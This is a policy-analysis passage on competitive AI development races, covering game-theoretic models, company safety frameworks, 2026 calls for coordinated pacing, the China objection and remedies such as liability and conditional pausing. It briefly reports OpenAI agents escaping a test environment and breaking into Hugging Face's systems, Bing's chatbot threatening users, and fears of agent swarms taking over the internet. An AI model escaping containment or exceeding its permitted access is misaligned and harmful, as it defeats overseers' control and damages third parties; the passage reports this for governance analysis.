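In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, researchers connected with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published a more detailed model called *Racing to the Precipice*, in which several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. As restated in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), each team has a capability c, between 0 and a maximum μ, which determines how fast it would go without safety precautions. Each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and the winner's s is the chance that its AI causes no disaster. The teams also have a degree of *enmity*, e. When e is 1, a team thinks losing is as bad as a disaster, and when e is 0, it doesn't mind who wins.

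Suppose μ and e both equal 1. If neither of two teams knows its own capability or its rival's, each chooses a safety level of μ/(2e), or 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. With n teams the level is μ/(ne), so five teams would each choose 0.2 and the risk would be 80%.

If all teams know each other's capabilities, the weaker team will cut its precautions to catch up, so the leader can win only by keeping its safety level at or below Δ/e, where Δ is its lead. With e = 1, a lead of 0.3 means a 70% risk. Two capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1 differ by a third on average, so the average risk is 67%, compared with 50% when no team knows any capabilities. The risk is higher because each team in a close race can see that slightly less safety would win it, whereas without that information the same cut would only modestly improve its chance of winning.

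This finding surprised Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, but it is compatible with the repeated game because the two involve different kinds of information. Restraint in the repeated game depends on developers knowing whether a rival is keeping its promises, while the damage in *Racing to the Precipice* comes from knowing how close the rival is. An inspector could therefore confirm that a company is following the rules without revealing how good its unreleased models are. At present, companies do nearly the opposite, advertising their capabilities and keeping their internal practices private. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how one company's announcement of a breakthrough pushes others to respond with their own releases, often by cutting short planned safety evaluations.

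Reducing enmity also lowers the risk. With e at 0.5 and full information, the average risk in the two-team example falls from 67% to about 42%. A *windfall clause*, under which developers promise to give away much of any enormous profit, is meant to work partly this way, by making winning less valuable.

*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that safety always slows development, and leaves out the fact that customers will sometimes pay for a more reliable product. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which developers bear most of the danger they create, and finds that private and public interests conflict only for certain combinations of risk and timescale. Regulating every race in the same way could therefore do harm by holding back development that was worth the risk.

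### What companies did when rivals moved

Before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Google had kept its own chatbots from the general public, partly for fear of damaging its reputation. Within weeks of the release, Google's managers had reportedly declared a "code red", and in early February 2023 Google and Microsoft announced rival products a day apart. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that a race was starting that day and that his company would "move fast". This fits the description in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) of companies that feel they must build and deploy quickly to survive. Google still showed some caution, opening its chatbot, Bard, to a group of testers and then through a waiting list.

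Some companies have since added provisions about their rivals to their safety policies. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it said it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

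The clause can be read as the punishment strategy from the repeated game, in which each side relaxes only if the other does. It is probably a weak deterrent, because a careless developer has little reason to care if OpenAI becomes less careful, and the public would bear much of the resulting harm. It mainly ties OpenAI's minimum standard to that of its least careful serious competitor. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that several of the twelve company policies it studied measure risk relative to competitors, which could let standards weaken everywhere at once. Most policies use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps such as pausing development, and they often leave unclear who would make the final decision. Scored against risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, the median company got 18%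 and the best, Anthropic, 34%.

In February 2026 Anthropic weakened its own policy by dropping a 2023 commitment to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Dawn (2026) reports that under the new policy, Anthropic may go ahead with a potentially dangerous model if competitors have almost caught up. Anthropic reasoned that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might end up less safe.

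In the two-developer game, this is a reasonable objection to being the developer that waits and gets 1, but the new policy also has a drawback. A company that promises restraint only while it is clearly ahead gives its competitors no reason to believe that restraint will last, since their own progress would end it. The old promise was valuable to outsiders because it did not depend on anyone else. Stelling and colleagues make the related point that when a company revises a policy without publishing its reasons, outsiders cannot tell a sensible change from a retreat.

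### Companies that held back anyway

Less than two months after dropping its commitment, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public. OpenAI paused parts of its development twice that summer and autumn. Under a strict reading of the two-developer game, neither company would have held back.

*Racing to the Precipice* explains this restraint better, because a leader in that model can be as cautious as its lead allows. Mythos Preview was several months ahead of other models at building exploits, and Anthropic could still sell its older models and use the new one itself. OpenAI's pauses lasted about two weeks each. In late September, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would delay its stock market launch until it could "make confident safety decisions". The company was meanwhile seeking at least $30 billion from private investors (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating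 ambition*). All of these decisions had drawbacks for the companies, but none required them to give up a leading position. Nobody has yet seen what either company would do if restraint meant falling a year behind.

A visible failure can also make haste unprofitable. When an advertisement for Bard contained a factual error in February 2023, Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Cruise's driverless taxi business never recovered from one badly handled accident. If shipping early carries a 20% chance of a failure that lowers the developer's payoff by 6, the expected loss is 1.2, enough to make waiting the better choice in the game. But the threat of such losses deters only failures that people notice and can trace to the company, and even those don't always stop a release. Microsoft kept its Bing chatbot available after it threatened users within days of its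 launch. Customers are even less likely to punish a company for an internal model that introduces unnoticed flaws into its successor.

Amodei thinks competition can improve safety as well as erode it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking recruits who joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they had turned down that this was the reason. After a few had done so, he writes, those companies usually became more interested in the practice. He also says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. He is not a neutral source, but the mechanism is plausible while skilled researchers are scarce. It should work best for practices that recruits can see and that barely slow a company down.

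### The appeals for coordination in 2026

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic called on the leading companies to consider a coordinated, verifiable pause. It said that several well-funded developers would have to take part and agree on what would start and end a pause and who would oversee it. One company could stop immediately, but this "would change who the front-runner is" and accomplish much less. The following Monday, OpenAI proposed an international organisation that could coordinate action, "including slowing frontier development when needed", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

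Employees went further on 28 July with a public letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to akrolsmir's copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), it had 1,134 signatures by the end of its first day, 267 of them anonymous. The total later passed 1,300. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. The letter's only request was that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

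The AI workers' letter did not ask any company to slow down, and it proposed no speed, date or threshold. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many signatories and said they did not want a pause, only the ability to have one later. The signatories disagreed with each other. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* cites Danny Sawyer of Google, who thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. The letter is good evidence of unease, but because it was vague enough to attract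 both men, it gives legislators little guidance on what to do.

The letter followed OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep expanding at full speed for much longer. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

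*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) gave the most specific plan so far. Companies would first give independent evaluators access like an employee's, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, so nobody could have used the time well. He now believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one at OpenAI might be able to take over much of the internet.

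Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* reports that Altman agreed within hours and promised to admit evaluators too, while Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was right but the details were unsettled, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. Admitting evaluators was the easiest part to accept because it does not by itself slow a company down.

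*Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) reports that President Trump rejected the idea as a "sick conspiracy" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Yet on 29 September he announced an accord with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia that he called "morally binding". The one-page document calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start".

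### Doubts about the case for pacing

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, separated the July letter's argument into three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that the option to slow down is a good response. It found support for rapid progress towards automation but was much less sure how far automation would speed up AI's capabilities. Anthropic's tests suggested that its Mythos models had started a steeper trend, but independent tests by Epoch AI showed no acceleration as of August 2026. Amodei wrote a month later that progress had become drastically faster since roughly the summer. He may be right, since he can see unreleased models that Epoch AI cannot, but outsiders therefore have to take a central premise of the argument on trust.

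The think tank also objected that "pacing" could mean almost anything. It proposed an if-then version, in which the government would first specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and at what level. Companies that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move chips and staff into safety research, or into spreading existing AI more widely. AI could still improve much faster under this rule than it does today. This proposal is better than the letter's, mainly because people who disagree about the danger can accept it, since those who expect no severe risk would also expect companies never to reach the threshold.

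Other critics suspect that the companies want protection from competition. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". An agreement between competitors to limit how fast they improve their products could also break antitrust law, and he acknowledged that some forms of coordination would need government support. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, has pointed out that OpenAI worked to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) describes a worry among developers of open-weight models that, if government review leaves their models out, customers may prefer closed models that appear to have official approval. The programmer Simon Willison records that there was also a dispute over open models in open letters the same summer, and that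 Anthropic denied ever having advocated a ban on them.

A company trapped in a dangerous race and a company seeking a cartel would both ask for government limits, so the request alone does not show a company's motive. The details of the rule are better evidence. A limit on the few largest training runs, or on using the newest models for AI research, would mostly restrain the leaders, while a costly licence for everyone would mostly restrain newcomers. Investors also have a reason to resist real limits, because so much money is at stake. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A company with such commitments would find a long slowdown very expensive, so it could plausibly support pacing in general and oppose particular versions of it.

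### China and other rivals abroad

The most influential objection to restraint is that China would not slow down. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead, nothing else would matter. He is right in the two-developer game, because a player who is sure its rival will ship gets 2 by shipping and 1 by waiting.

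That conclusion depends on the numbers in the table, which Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). They argue that the winner of a race is less likely to gain decisive power than supporters of racing suppose, partly because a rival could steal its model, and that racing makes humans more likely to lose control altogether. In their version of the game, racing alone is no better than nobody racing, which changes the 4 in the table to a 3, so racing no longer dominates. Each side could then wait without regret if it trusted the other to wait, but it would still race if it expected the other to. Fear would be the main obstacle to restraint, and better information could reduce it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing instead encourages secrecy, and that officials afraid of falling behind might accept a double-digit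 risk of losing control.

Slowing down at home may also slow a foreign competitor that relies on copying. Suppose American developers are eight months ahead and work at half speed for a year, making six months' worth of normal progress.

| Source of the rival's progress | Rival's progress that year | American lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely its own research | 12 months | 2 months |
| Half its own, half copied | 9 months | 5 months |
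| Entirely copied | 6 months | 8 months |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth for China. Chinese developers learn from American models, but they also publish original research, and a lack of advanced chips may limit them more than a lack of ideas. The type of slowdown also matters, because a rule that slowed internal research but not public release would leave imitators as much to copy as before, at least for a while.

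A larger US lead over China would make restraint easier, which is why Amodei and the Institute for Progress combine pacing with tighter controls on chip exports. The combination is awkward because China has less reason to agree to mutual limits with a country that is trying to widen the gap, although it might take talks more seriously if it could not catch up by waiting. In his November essay, Amodei welcomes a US–China hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is much less than an agreement on speed, but both governments want to know about an escaped model, whoever built it.

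### Comparing the remedies

Binding law provides the penalty that the simple game lacks, and it covers companies that would never volunteer. But the penalty has to be large enough to matter, and California's maximum fine of $1 million would hardly affect a company raising $30 billion. In his November essay, Amodei proposed that federal legislation include risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" to prevent fully automated self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Such a law would stop one American company from undercutting another, but it would not bind foreign developers, and Congress has passed nothing like it. The state legislators behind three existing AI laws have called on developers to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" themselves, in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026).

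International agreements are possible, but they depend on each party being able to check the others. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues describe chips that securely report what code they are running, spot checks of computations, and power meters that reveal roughly what a data centre is doing. None of this technology is mature, and by some optimistic counts barely 50 people worldwide are working on it. They warn that without such tools, pacing could become a euphemism for a pause. Rivals have accepted intrusive checks before, as when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to let each other's inspectors visit missile sites. But missiles are easier to count than uses of a model, and a data centre running AI research looks much like one serving customers.

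The White House accord contains no penalty, so it would change nothing in a single round of the game. It could still help in repeated play if its outside evaluators reported breaches that competitors could not otherwise see. The government's voluntary review might help in a similar way with internal use. Fortune cites reports that companies' own staff would have only limited access to a model during the 30-day review, which would temporarily close the usual gap between internal use and release.

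Liability makes developers pay for the harm they cause and lets them decide how to avoid it, so no official has to choose the right speed. It suits damage that a court can measure and trace, such as a break-in by an escaped agent, but works badly for the largest risks. If a release has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected harm is $10 billion, but a company that could pay at most $100 billion would expect to pay only $1 billion. Liability also does little about a harm that leaves nobody able to sue. Compulsory insurance would help with harms between these extremes, since insurers would want to inspect the company before an accident.

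A company can avoid the risk of waiting alone by making a conditional commitment, a promise to wait if its rivals do. *Coordinated Pausing*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a version triggered by tests. When tests find dangerous capabilities in a model, its developer pauses the relevant work, and the other developers are told and pause too, until they have suitable precautions. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that companies should pause after finding sufficiently dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's 2025 clause and Anthropic's 2026 change are also conditional, but they specify when a company may relax. A company that meant to wait with others could instead publish its conditions for stopping: which work it would stop, which rivals would also have to stop, and whose inspection it would accept as proof. Publishing such an offer would not lose a company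 its position, and a rival's refusal to match it would be informative.
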